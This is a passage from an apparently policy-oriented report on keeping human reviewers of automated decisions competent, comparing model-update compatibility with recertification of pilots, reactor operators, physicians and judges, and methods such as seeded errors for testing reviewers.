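| Old version | 100 | 8 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 24 |
| New version | 60 | 1 of 10 | 40 of 50 | 41 |

The system makes 40% fewer errors, but the errors that caseworkers miss harm about 70% more people. These figures are illustrative. An update that removed errors without adding new ones would help everyone. Bansal and colleagues therefore propose measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In this example, it is 850 out of 900, or about 94%.

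Bansal and colleagues also found that ordinary machine learning methods did not reliably produce compatible updates when tested on data about reoffending, deaths in hospital and credit risk. Developers can train a new version to avoid errors the old one did not make, but may have to give up some accuracy. Otherwise, someone has to tell reviewers which errors are new and let them practise on examples. An experienced caseworker may need this more than a new recruit, who has no old habits to unlearn.

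How often this happens depends on the system. Some AI companies now release new models every few weeks, so a reviewer whose employer always switched to the latest one could be out of date within her first month. Many systems that decide about benefits or credit change far less often, and one that compares declared income with tax records may run on the same rules for years. Employers using these systems could reasonably retrain reviewers at each update, provided that somebody checks between updates whether the system's errors have changed.

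## What have professions that retest their members found?

Some professions don't rely on initial training or experience alone to keep their members competent. American airline captains and nuclear reactor operators have to show every year that they can still do the job, and many American physicians have to keep answering exam questions. Testing people on the task itself makes good sense, although nobody has measured how many accidents it prevents. The evidence for compulsory recertification in medicine is weaker. Exam scores help identify doctors whose patients do better, but doctors who had to recertify have given much the same care as doctors who didn't.

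### Hours, exams and performance tests

A duty to stay certified can mean three quite different things:

| Requirement | Example | What meeting it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of further education | Physicians earn one credit for each hour of teaching | The person attended |
| Periodic knowledge exam | Internists answer questions on diagnosis and treatment | The person knows, or can look up, the right answers |
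| Periodic performance test | Pilots handle emergencies in a simulator | The person could do the task on the day, in the situations tested |

A caseworker could meet the first requirement by attending a yearly seminar, and the second by answering a question about whether back pay counts as income. Only the third would show whether she rejects a wrong recommendation when she is given one.

Hours are the easiest of the three to count and the weakest evidence of skill. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA*, a commentary on the physicians' system, reports the objection that more hours of education do not necessarily improve anyone's knowledge or work. An hours requirement would have given full credit for the yearly security course at UC San Diego Health, although the course probably did little to stop employees from clicking on malicious links. A seminar is still a sensible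 way to tell caseworkers that the income rules have changed.

Real schemes often combine these requirements. The American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) requires physicians to earn 100 points from approved activities every five years and also to meet an exam requirement. A study of the whole scheme can't show which part made a difference.

### How airlines recheck their pilots

Part 121 of the US aviation regulations sets out several overlapping checks for airline pilots. In the current text, published in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, a captain needs all of the following to keep flying:

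- three takeoffs and landings in that type of aircraft within the past 90 days, which can be in an approved simulator
- a proficiency check in that type within the past 12 months
- a second proficiency check, or a simulator training course, within the past 6 months
- a *line check* within the past 12 months, in which an examiner watches the captain do the job on at least one flight over a typical route

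In a proficiency check, the pilot performs a prescribed list of manoeuvres and procedures, often in a simulator. The examiner is a government official or a *check pilot*. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024), the agency approves check pilots based on their knowledge, training, experience and demonstrated ability. If the pilot fails a manoeuvre, the examiner can give extra training during the check and have the pilot repeat the manoeuvre. A pilot who still can't perform satisfactorily may not fly for the airline until they pass a new check.

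A captain who misses the 90-day requirement has to make three takeoffs and landings under a check pilot's supervision. At least one takeoff must include a simulated failure of the most critical engine, so the captain has to handle an emergency as well as routine flying.

The rules are looser for copilots. They need either a proficiency check or a simulator course every 12 months, and either a check or a training session that simulates a normal flight every 24 months. As the rules are worded, a copilot could meet them through training alone. Under the eCFR, training or a check completed a month early or late counts as on time.

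Each check applies to a particular type of aircraft. A captain who passed in one type last month still needs a check before commanding another, unless the regulator has accepted that the two are closely related and the airline can show an equivalent level of safety. An agency could similarly require its reviewers to take a new check when a new model makes different errors, though a minor update might not require one.

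### How nuclear plants recheck their operators

The federal rules on reactor operators' licences, also in the eCFR, require each operator to go through a requalification programme that lasts no more than two years, and to start the next one promptly afterwards. Operators must pass a comprehensive written exam and an annual operating test, in which they show that they understand and can perform the actions needed for a broad sample of the plant's tasks. In its inspection procedure, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission interprets this as one operating test every calendar year and one written exam every two years.

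The standard programme lists what operators must practise where it applies to their plant. They practise responding to a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power every year, and to a failed nuclear instrument and a malfunctioning automatic control system every two years. Plants can replace this list with their own programme if the regulator approves it.

The plant also uses the test results to decide which subjects operators need retraining in, and an operator who does badly can enter an accelerated programme. If an operator fails, the regulator may require more training, and proof that it was completed, before the operator returns to licensed duties.

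Operators who pass must also work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter to stay active. Anyone who falls short has to complete 40 hours under supervision before working alone again. The standard programme also requires operators to know about changes to the plant's design and procedures. Most of the laws on human review don't require reviewers to know about changes to the system they review.

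Who runs the test matters because an employer that is short of staff has a reason to pass people. Every operator used to have to pass an exam run by the regulator during the six-year licence (NRC, 1994). Under the current rules the regulator may still run its own exam, but it normally accepts results from the plant's exams and has its examiners look at them. A benefits agency that tested its own reviewers would have the same conflict of interest, probably without a specialist regulator looking at the results.

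### Which skills do pilots keep?

Regular checks don't preserve every skill. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports a simulator test of 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers turned off different parts of the automation to see what the pilots could still do.

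The pilots' hand-flying skills remained reasonably good. They mostly kept to their assigned course, altitude and speed without the autopilot or the display that tells them how to steer, even though only two of the 16 ever practised this way. They had much more trouble navigating without the flight computer, when they had to follow the charts and work out what came next. Only one pilot completed the arrival, approach and abandoned landing without a significant error. Three descended below the minimum safe altitude on the chart.

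The researchers then secretly disabled the fault warnings and made some instruments give false readings. The pilots had to notice the fault for themselves, much as people reviewing automated decisions do. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
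| Heading indicator was off | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close to a stall |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each problem, but many kept following the faulty instrument. All five who didn't check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, as did seven of the 11 who checked. A caseworker can fail in the same way if she notices that a file looks odd but confirms the recommendation anyway. She would still pass a test that measured only whether she noticed.

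Seven of the pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling readings during their airline's recurrent training, but they did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that this training may cover only a few familiar failures, which would fit Bahner's finding that practice with one kind of failure didn't help with another. With only seven such pilots, the study could also have missed a real benefit.

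The study didn't test the same pilots earlier in their careers, so it can't prove that their navigation had got worse. But in a 1971 experiment described by Casner and colleagues, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The trainees' physical control of the aircraft had held up well, but their memory for procedures and other mental skills had declined significantly. Arthur and colleagues also found that mental skills fade more than physical ones.

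Studies disagree somewhat about whether automation erodes hand-flying skills. *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, concluded that it does erode the fine motor skills involved. The two studies may be compatible, because Casner and colleagues only counted large errors, such as straying more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude. A pilot could become noticeably less precise without making errors that large.

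Pilots whose minds wandered more often made more navigation errors, and mind-wandering accounted for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues think that pilots who actively follow what the automation is doing may keep their mental skills. But people who are easily distracted may navigate badly for other reasons. If actively following the automation does preserve skills, how reviewers work between tests matters as much as how often they are tested.

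### How much of the safety record is due to retesting?

Flying on a major airline is very safe, but it is hard to tell how much of that is due to regular checks of pilots. All the pilots covered by the rules are checked, so there is no similar group of untested pilots to compare them with. Aircraft, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation have also improved over the decades. Similarly, serious accidents at nuclear plants are too rare to show whether an annual test works better than one every three years.

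There is still a good argument for these checks that doesn't depend on accident statistics. A pilot who can't control the aircraft after an engine failure is dangerous, and the check finds such pilots and stops them from flying. This works even if the check makes no one more skilful, as long as it is close enough to the job that people who fail it would also do badly at work.

But the argument applies only to what the test includes. Casner's pilots were checked regularly, and most still had trouble with navigation or silent instrument failures. A reviewer who passed a yearly test on wrong income figures could be just as unprepared for a missing child.

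### Do physicians who must recertify give better care?

Medicine, unlike aviation, has a comparison group. In 1990 the American Board of Internal Medicine (ABIM) stopped issuing lifetime certificates to internists. Physicians who already had one kept it, but those certified later had to recertify every ten years.

Two studies in the same issue of the medical journal JAMA used this split. *Association between imposition of a Maintenance of Certification requirement* (2014) compared internists certified in 1991, who had to complete the programme in 2001, with internists certified in 1989, who were exempt. Its main measure was hospital stays that better outpatient care might have prevented.

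| | Had to recertify | Exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 956 | 974 |
| Avoidable stays per 1,000 patients a year, 1999–2000 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Avoidable stays per 1,000 patients a year, 2002–2005 | 61.8 | 61.4 |
| Yearly cost per patient, 1999–2000 | $5,157 | $5,133 |
| Yearly cost per patient, 2002–2005 | $7,633 | $7,793 |

Avoidable hospital stays rose by almost the same amount in both groups. After adjustment, the difference was 0.1 per 1,000 patients (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.9), so the requirement is unlikely to have prevented more than about 3% of these stays. Costs grew by $167 less per patient each year in the group that had to recertify, a saving of about 2.5%. The similar rise in avoidable stays provides no evidence that this saving came from withholding care that patients needed.

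This is a strong design for the question, because physicians certified two years apart should be very similar in other ways. But both groups were still fairly early in their careers. The study followed the exempt physicians for at most 16 years after certification, so it doesn't show the effects of holding a lifetime certificate for 30 years.

In the other, smaller study, *Association between physician time-unlimited vs time-limited internal medicine board certification*, Hayes, Jackson and colleagues compared 71 internists who held time-limited certificates with 34 who held lifetime certificates at four hospitals for military veterans. They found no significant difference on any of ten measures, including cancer screening and control of blood pressure and diabetes.

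Some of the estimates were too imprecise to tell us much. The odds that a patient received aspirin after a heart attack could have been anywhere from 42% lower to 68% higher if the physician had a time-limited certificate. Hayes and colleagues also adjusted for years since certification, which is hard to separate from the type of certificate because almost everyone with a lifetime certificate had certified earlier. The study provides no evidence that recertification improves quality, but a study of 105 physicians can't establish that it has no effect. A Dr Teirstein nevertheless comments on the website of a rival certifying body that the study "completely and simply" supports that view.

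The wider literature is mixed. *Review of Mandatory Maintenance of Certification in the USA* cites an analysis of 33 studies, of which 16 linked recertification to better outcomes, 14 found no association and three linked it to worse ones. The studies were too weak to support firm conclusions, and the count gives small and large studies equal weight. An earlier review, *Maintenance of certification in Internal Medicine* (Buscemi, Wang and colleagues, 2013), likewise found no strong evidence that certified or recertified internists have better patient outcomes.

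### Exam scores do predict patient outcomes

Later studies have mostly compared doctors with high and low scores, and their results are more favourable to exams. Gray, Vandergrift and colleagues (2024), in *Associations of Internal Medicine Residency Milestone Ratings and Certification Examination Scores*, studied 6,898 newly trained hospital doctors and more than 455,000 hospital stays. Patients of doctors in the top quarter on the initial certification exam were 8.0% less likely to die within seven days than those of doctors in the bottom quarter. Since 3.5% of patients died within seven days, that is roughly three fewer deaths per 1,000 stays.

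The ratings doctors received at the end of their hospital training predicted none of the outcomes. This suggests that employers may not be able to rely on a supervisor's appraisal in place of a test. A supervisor may see that a caseworker is punctual and writes clear justifications, but not know which wrong recommendations she accepts.

The newer, continuous assessment gives similar results. ABIM (2025) reports a study of more than 4,000 hospital doctors in which patients of the top-scoring quarter were 8% less likely to die within seven days than patients of the bottom quarter. Almanac's *Low-value Services and Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment Performance* (2026) reports that, among general internists, high scorers' patients were slightly less likely to receive tests and treatments of little value (28.6% against 31.0%).

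Doctors who score higher may also keep up better with change. In 2019 new guidelines encouraged doctors to prescribe two classes of drug to more people with type 2 diabetes. ABIM reports that use of one class grew over 30% more among patients of high-scoring endocrinologists than among patients of low-scoring ones. For the other class, growth did not differ by score.

None of these studies shows that taking the exam improved care. In the 2025 study, the patients were in hospital in the two years before their doctors began the assessment, so the assessment can't have caused their better results. More knowledgeable doctors scored higher and had probably been giving better care already. Several of the studies also involve the board's own researchers, and the board has an interest in showing that its exams are worth taking.

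Exam scores are still useful to an employer deciding which people need help, but testing individuals has limits. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality?*, a study of American licensing exams, attributes 5% of the variability in patients' likelihood of dying to physicians and 12% to hospitals. The office where reviewers work may likewise matter more than their individual skill.

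But better workplaces may not make up for a lack of knowledge. *Physician Clinical Knowledge, Practice Infrastructure, and Quality of Care* (2019), a study of 1,301 physicians, found that well-organised practices gave better care only when the physician had scored well on the recertification exam. In the housing benefit case, moving the payslip to the summary screen would be much more helpful to someone who knows the rule on back pay than to someone who doesn't.

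### Cost, relevance and the physicians' revolt

Many physicians resent having to recertify. *Primary care physicians' perceptions of practice improvement as a professional responsibility* reports that almost 70% of general internists are dissatisfied with the programme, and that physicians particularly dislike its cost and the time it takes. In 2014 the board was asking for an assessment every two years as well as a high-stakes exam every ten, and internists "went into open revolt" (Gilman, Miller and Goldstein, 2017, *Board Certification*).

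Physicians pay $220 a year for a first certificate and $120 for each additional one, plus $700 if they choose the ten-year exam, according to MDedge. By one estimate that MDedge cites, keeping a certificate can cost tens of thousands of dollars, mostly because of the hours physicians spend preparing for the ten-year exam. If an agency made its reviewers revise for a yearly exam, most of the cost would also come from their working time.

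The more serious objection is that a specialist who sees the same few conditions every week may have to study many others that she never treats. One physician argues in *Maintenance of Certification* that doctors should certify "once and for life" and then direct their own learning, because only they know what their patients need. This is the most persuasive argument for one-off certification, since a tailored course probably is more useful than a general one. But it assumes that people can tell what they have forgotten, and the passport officers and face-comparison trainees described earlier give good reason to doubt that.

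The board has changed the scheme a good deal since the revolt. Most physicians now choose its Longitudinal Knowledge Assessment, which began in 2022. They receive 30 questions a quarter for five years and don't need to prepare. MDedge notes that they can answer on a phone with reference books open. They learn whether they were right immediately after each answer. ABIM says that participants spend less than an hour a quarter on the questions, or under 20 hours over the five years. They can leave 100 of the 600 questions unopened. Some specialists can now take a version with more questions about the conditions they usually treat.

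The board defends the scheme by pointing out that 70% of participants call the new assessment fair (Fierce Healthcare's *ABIM*) and that the annual fee covers it. In a survey the board cites, 95% of respondents said they had learned from the questions, and 73% said they had changed patient care or intended to. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, as the misplaced confidence of the face-comparison trainees showed. The board accepts that no exam can capture everything about being a physician, but argues in an ABIM blog post that certification shows the profession's accountability to society.

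The American Board of Internal Medicine has dropped its rule about earning points every two years. In *Did ABIM MOC reform actually fix the problem for physicians* (KevinMD, 2026), a physician asks whether this merely removed one layer from a broken system, and complains that the board's questions may still not reflect what doctors see in practice.

So far the new assessment has also removed hardly anyone. Physicians who fail at the end of the five years must pass the long exam the following year to stay certified, but the first cycles don't end until December 2026. Until then, physicians meet the requirement by taking part. According to ABIM, 99% of the certificates due for assessment in 2025 met the requirement, 90% of those through the new assessment. Of the 940 that didn't, 820 belonged to physicians who didn't attempt the long exam in their final year, and 120 to physicians who failed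 it.

Removing so few doctors can't improve care much. Suppose the 1% who dropped out were all as weak as the bottom quarter in the 2025 study, and doctors from the top quarter took over their patients. The gap between those quarters was 4.1 deaths per 1,000 hospital stays, so this would prevent about one death per 24,000 stays. Any larger benefit would have to come from what the other 99% learn. No study has yet measured that benefit by comparing patients' outcomes with and without the new assessment.

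### What carries over to reviewers

The evidence that skills fade is much stronger than the evidence that compulsory recertification improves results. Skill decay gives an agency a reason to check its reviewers, but a yearly exam may not restore the skills they have lost. Whether the exam helps depends on how closely it resembles the work and whether failing it has consequences.

The pilots' and operators' checks are better models than the physicians' exams because they require people to act, not just know the answer, and because a person who fails can be kept from the job until they improve. The physicians' quarterly questions do, however, give quick feedback on wrong answers, which reviewers badly need.

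But pilots are easier to test than reviewers. An examiner who switches off an engine in a simulator knows what has gone wrong, and the right response is in a manual. An engine failure also tends to be obvious, whereas a wrong recommendation usually looks like a right one. Detecting Casner's silent instrument failures is therefore closer to a reviewer's work than handling most simulator emergencies.

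How far an agency can imitate the simulator depends on the decision. A file about back pay has a right answer under the benefits office's rules, so an agency can use it in a test. Parole is harder to test because if a reviewer accepts a high risk score and keeps a prisoner in custody, nobody finds out whether he would have reoffended. Even with a perfect forecast, people could disagree about how much risk justifies another year in prison. An examiner could test whether the reviewer notices that the score includes another man's conviction, but not whether she was right to refuse parole.

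## How are judges trained and checked after appointment?

Judges make many decisions that, like parole decisions, have no agreed right answer. In England and Wales they train before hearing their first case and at intervals afterwards, and volunteer magistrates must also pass regular appraisals. But judges have good reasons for resisting outside tests, and checking their work is difficult. American evidence suggests that a two-week course can change judges' decisions for years, but doesn't show that the decisions become more accurate. A large American programme that checked judges' draft decisions had no measurable effect on how those decisions fared on appeal.

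### Why judges are hard to test

Judicial independence means that judges decide cases without pressure from the government or anyone else with a stake in the result. If a minister could set a yearly test and dismiss the judges who failed it, she could use it to remove judges who ruled against her. Even a fair test might lead judges to wonder what the examiner wanted to hear. The Judicial College (2025) trains about 24,000 judges, magistrates, coroners and legal advisers in England and Wales. To protect judicial independence, it has judges train other judges, especially on legal matters.

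It is also unclear what a test would measure. A judge who applies a repealed law has made a mistake, and a higher court can correct it. But two competent judges could sentence the same burglar to eight and fourteen months without either being wrong, so an examiner can't calculate a catch rate for many sentences. Appeals reveal some errors, but only in cases that somebody appeals.

### Magistrates and judges in England and Wales

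Magistrates are volunteers who sit part-time and have a legal adviser. Under *The Justices of the Peace Rules 2016* (2016), they may not sit in an adult, youth or family court until they have completed an approved course for that court. They need a further course before they can preside.

According to the Magistrates' Association's *Magistrates' training*, new magistrates observe hearings, complete online courses and have a mentor at some of their sittings. They have their first appraisal 12 to 18 months after appointment, then another at least every four years, or every two years if they preside. To continue sitting, they must show that they can make judicial decisions, manage themselves and work in a team.

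This is a form of recertification. The rules require magistrates to have "the necessary competence", the same phrase the AI Act uses for people who oversee high-risk systems. But the magistrates' rules also require a local committee to check that competence.

Most members of these committees are magistrates themselves, which protects independence but has drawbacks. The charity Transform Justice criticised an earlier version of the system, in which magistrates were appraised every three years. The appraiser observed for half a day while sitting on the same bench, and the magistrate knew the date in advance. The two often knew each other, so the appraiser might be reluctant to criticise.

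Half a day is also a very small sample of a magistrate's work. The Judiciary of England and Wales (2019) sets a minimum of 13 sitting days a year, or 52 days over four years. If appraisals still last half a day, the appraiser would see about 1% of the work of a magistrate who sat the minimum. That may be enough to notice that she interrupts witnesses, but probably not to see how she handles a type of case that comes up twice a year.

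Magistrates may not learn much from their mistakes between appraisals. In about 2014, the charity Transform Justice reported that there was no system for telling magistrates when someone had appealed against their decisions, or what the result was. One magistrate said that colleagues wanted to know because "it's education to know whether you're getting it right or not". Some youth court magistrates sat only a few times a year, and the charity thought this made it practically impossible for them to keep their skills. The Judicial College has since taken over magistrates' training, so some of this may have improved.

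Professional judges must complete an induction before hearing cases in any area of law, and another if they move to a new area. After about a year, new criminal judges must attend a seminar where they can discuss problems from real cases. Judges who hear cases about murder, serious sexual offences or public family law, which includes taking children into care, must complete further training at least every three years. In other areas the minimum varies.

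These requirements only cover completing courses, so meeting them doesn't show what a judge can do. But some of the courses include useful exercises, such as the small-group sentencing exercises in the murder course. A judge who would give an imaginary offender five years more than everyone else in her group can learn that her sentence is unusual, without anyone having to decide which sentence is right.

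### A two-week course that changed decisions

From 1976 to 1998, American federal judges could attend an all-expenses-paid, two-week economics course at a beachside hotel. The Law and Economics Center, which organised the course, received much of its funding from pro-business foundations and corporations. The teachers included Milton Friedman and Paul Samuelson. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended.

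Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, studied how judges' decisions changed after the course. The course was often full and admitted judges in order of application, so the year a judge attended depended partly on when there was room. The researchers compared the change in each judge's decisions with the decisions of judges on the same court who attended at other times. Courts assigned cases more or less at random, so these judges should have had similar cases.

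| What changed after the course | Size of the change | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal court opinions | About 0.3 standard deviations more | It faded in the long run |
| Appeal judges' votes against labour and environmental agencies | 16 to 17 percentage points more | Yes |
| Trial judges' use of prison after a conviction | About 6 percentage points more | Clear for two years, then uncertain |

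The change in the judges' votes lasted longer than the change in their vocabulary. Anyone who assessed the course only by the judges' writing would have concluded that its effect had worn off. But the difference in language between these judges and others may also have shrunk because the others were learning economics elsewhere.

The effects also fit what the course taught. Friedman, who argued for legalising drugs, usually began his lectures with that subject. Ash and colleagues found a smaller increase in prison sentences for drug crimes (4 points, which could be chance) than for other crimes (8 points).

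The two weeks of teaching may not explain all of this change. Judges were already becoming more likely to vote against the agencies in the three years before they attended. That trend disappeared in some versions of the analysis, but Ash and colleagues can't rule out that judges signed up because their views were already changing. After the course, the Center also sent judges material, invited them to events and ran advanced courses for those who had taken the first one. Some of the lasting effect may come from this later contact, which would make the course a poor example of one-off training.

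The study also can't show that the judges' decisions improved. A judge who votes against an environmental agency more often may have learned to recognise bad regulations (a rise in discriminability), or she may need less persuading to reject any regulation (a change in threshold). To tell these apart, the researchers would need to know which regulations deserved to fail, and people disagree about that for political as well as legal reasons. Ash and colleagues cite earlier research which found that higher courts were less likely to reverse antitrust decisions by judges who had taken the course. That is some evidence of better decisions, but only in a field where courts had come to accept economic analysis.

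An agency that trains reviewers could have a similar influence. A course that focused on the problems caused by needlessly rejecting recommendations might make caseworkers more reluctant to reject wrong ones for years afterwards, so it matters who writes the course and what they want from the decisions. This is also a good argument for having judges trained by other judges.

### A quality check that did not improve decisions

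The US Board of Veterans' Appeals rules on veterans' challenges to decisions about their benefits. Attorneys checked its judges' work, which makes it one of the closest parallels to a benefits office that checks its reviewers.

Starting in 1998, the Board had a team of experienced attorneys review a small random sample of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it. A veteran unhappy with the decision could appeal to a separate court, which could reverse it or send it back to the Board (a *remand*).

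Because the Board selected drafts for review at random, researchers could measure whether the reviews worked. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, used data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board selected 5–10% of drafts. Veterans were about as likely to appeal against reviewed decisions as unreviewed ones, and the court was about as likely to send reviewed decisions back. The sample was large enough to rule out an effect of any practical importance.

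The Board's measure of quality helps to explain this. It published an "accuracy rate", the share of reviewed decisions in which its attorneys found no error, which was between 91% and 95% for over a decade. Every error the attorneys reported lowered the rate, so the Board had a reason to count as few errors as possible. If the attorneys faulted only 6 drafts in every 100, the other 94 went out unchanged, and the review could hardly have made much difference to appeals.

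The attorneys were indeed lenient. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, by two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, compares the attorneys' findings with the court's on the same decisions. The attorneys found inadequate reasoning only one-sixth as often as the court did. When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as free of error, the court reversed or sent back about three-quarters of them.

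The three-quarters figure doesn't show that most of the Board's decisions were wrong, because veterans are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and a poorly explained decision may still have the right result. The comparison between the two groups is better evidence, because both reviewed the reasoning in the same decisions.

The programme did, however, help the Board's reputation. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude that the Board used it to reassure Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames, who had run the Board's quality review office, says in SIEPR's *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system* that the Board wasted some of its most talented attorneys on producing an "essentially arbitrary number".

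Workload was another problem. Ho and Marcus report that judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, each typically with thousands of pages of evidence. One judge told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed." The Board decided 62% more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported an accuracy rate of 94%. The rate is probably a poor measure of judges' care if it barely changes when they have much less time for each case.

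The problems continued after the study. *VA Disability Benefits* (2023), a report by the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the court had sent back about 80% of appealed decisions over three years, often because of inadequate explanations. The Board had not fully analysed why. According to Board officials, judges now get a monthly report on which of their decisions the court has sent back, and each case returns to the judge who signed the decision. Judges must also respond within 10 days when a reviewer finds an error in a draft.

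GAO also recommended that the Board study how consistently its judges decide. The Board refused, arguing that judges should be free from pressure and that some variation is appropriate because every case is different. GAO replied that the study was meant to find out whether some judges misunderstood the law, so that the Board could offer training, and not to force judges to agree.

GAO has the better argument. Independence is a good reason not to punish a judge for being stricter than her colleagues, but a weaker reason not to check whether she is. The Board could study consistency and give each judge only her own results, or publish the results without names. It already evaluates judges partly on how many cases they decide, which may put at least as much pressure on them as such a study would.

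### Shorter training for temporary immigration judges

The American immigration courts show that the Board's concern about pressure is still serious. Immigration judges decide whether people can stay in the United States, but they work for the Justice Department, not the independent judiciary. In August 2025 the department changed its rules so that lawyers without experience of immigration law could serve as temporary judges, and the Pentagon authorised up to 600 military lawyers to do so.

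The military lawyers replacing fired immigration judges would get about two weeks of training, a US official told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025). Permanent judges previously had six weeks of training followed by two years on probation, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Trump replaces fired immigration judges with military lawyers*. Former judges quoted in The New Republic's *Trump’s New Immigration Judges Include a Men’s Rights Lawyer* recall five weeks of observation, mock trials and practice with mentors, while the judges' association says there that training now lasts three weeks.

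In the official rule, quoted by the law firm MyAttorneyUSA, the government promises temporary judges the same "comprehensive, continuing training and support" as other judges. If the department keeps that promise, the first two weeks matter less. The Center for Immigration Studies, in *Pentagon to Send 600 Lawyers to Serve as ‘Temporary Immigration Judges’*, defends dropping the experience requirement, pointing out that permanent judges never had to have practised immigration law. It also quotes the department's explanation that too few retired judges were willing to return.

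Critics doubt that two weeks is enough. Margaret Stock, an immigration lawyer and retired Army officer who has taught immigration law at West Point, says in Santa Monica Daily Press' *Trump administration taps Army Reserve and National Guard for temporary immigration judges* that the subject is "worse than tax law" and constantly changing. She says military lawyers learn only a little of it. The American Immigration Council, as summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, objects that temporary judges' renewable six-month terms leave little time for training and make them vulnerable to political pressure. The government decides whether they get another term, whereas magistrates in England have to satisfy a committee of other magistrates.

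The government has appointed far fewer temporary judges than the Pentagon authorised. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026), an analysis of court records, counts 53 new temporary judges and 192 new permanent ones in the 2026 financial year. The latest groups have been mostly permanent. The Justice Department swore in 77 permanent and 5 temporary judges in May, according to CBS News' *Trump administration onboards largest-ever class of new immigration judges*, and EOIR (2026), the office that runs the courts, announced 35 permanent and 3 temporary judges in August.

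In June 2026, immigration judges denied 94% of asylum claims. It is tempting to blame the shorter training, but several facts count against that:

- The share of successful claims was already falling before the changes, from over 50% to 32% under the previous administration.
- Temporary judges make up only about 7% of the judges who decided asylum cases that year.
- Of the 130 judges who decided asylum cases throughout 2021 to 2026, three-quarters denied a larger share in 2026 than in 2021. The increase averaged 33 percentage points.

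The last fact matters most, because those judges took the job before the training was shortened. CBS News reports two other likely causes, neither of which longer training would have prevented. The department has issued directives and binding decisions that sharply restrict when judges can grant asylum, and it has removed more than 100 judges, some of whom believe they lost their jobs for not ordering enough deportations. Judges who remain may be following the new law, protecting their jobs or both.

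Local figures have the same weakness. L.A. TACO's *Trump’s ‘Deportation Judges’ Take Over Has Begun* (2026) reports that newly appointed judges in Los Angeles order removal in 77% of cases, but also that 57% of people there miss their hearings, which leads to many removal orders.

A denial rate also does not show how many denials were wrong. A better study would compare temporary and permanent judges who started at the same time in the same court, with cases assigned at random, and count how often higher courts found legal errors in their decisions. Basic facts about the programme are hard to obtain. Betancourt (2026), in *ACLU of Mass. sues feds over records on military personnel*, reports that a civil liberties group has sued for records about the military judges.

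### How judges use risk scores

Some judges also review automated outputs. In 2011 Kentucky passed a law requiring judges to consider a risk score when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges at first changed how they set bail, but gradually returned to their old habits.

The judges came to give the score less weight, which is roughly the opposite of automation bias. They may have learned where the score was unreliable, or they may have been ignoring useful information. The feedback they received may also have pushed them away from the score. A judge is likely to hear when a defendant she released commits another crime but, as with parole, not when she detained someone needlessly. Needless detentions are also hard to identify for researchers trying to count judges' mistakes.

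Police in the Basque Country use a tool called EPV-R to estimate the risk of severe violence by a partner, and judges later began using it too. The EDPS says that judges and police officers reportedly often lacked the training to interpret the tool's results. They were unsure how much weight to give the scores, and in some cases followed them uncritically. The EDPS gives no figures, so it isn't clear how common this was.

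A hypothetical example shows why risk labels are hard to interpret. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 reported cases will lead to severe violence, and that a tool labels 200 cases high risk, including 15 of those 20. Only 7.5% of the high-risk cases will lead to severe violence, so a judge would be badly mistaken to read "high risk" as "he will probably attack her". But that rate is 12 times the rate among the other 800 cases, so it would also be a mistake to ignore the label. The remaining five severe cases are among those 800, so a judge still needs to look for other signs of danger when the score is low.

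A course can teach this arithmetic in an afternoon, and a test can check it without threatening a judge's independence, because it has a right answer even when the decision about a protection order doesn't. Judges can also be taught and tested on spotting factual errors behind a score, such as a conviction that belongs to another man. *Human Oversight of the automated decision making process*, a talk by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) to a Council of Europe network on technology in the courts, suggests that reviewers ask whether the data was lawful, necessary and fair, as well as whether the outcome is correct.

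## How can a reviewer's skill be tested while the work goes on?

The best way to find out whether reviewers catch errors is to put known errors among their ordinary files and count how many they reject. Airports test baggage screeners this way, and screeners who score well also tend to find more real weapons. But judging one person with any precision takes dozens of test errors, and many reviewers handle too few files for that. Other methods can partly make up for this.

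| Method | What the tester changes | What the reviewer sees | What the tester scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Adds files with outputs known to be wrong | What looks like an ordinary file | Share of the errors she rejects |
| Reliance drill | Weakens the system's advice on purpose | The usual system, giving bad advice | Whether she rejects the bad advice |
| Test without the system | Removes the system's output | Only the evidence | Whether she reaches the right answer herself |
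| Independent double review | Gives the same file to two people | An ordinary file | Errors that one caught and the other missed |
| Audit of past decisions | Nothing | Nothing, since she has finished the file | Errors in decisions she has already made |

### Why override rates do not measure skill

How often reviewers overrule the system is a poor measure of their skill, although most employers could count overrides instead of testing reviewers. The EDPS checklist lists override frequency as a possible indicator of good oversight. In *Human review*, the ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reasons for it, and this log is useful.

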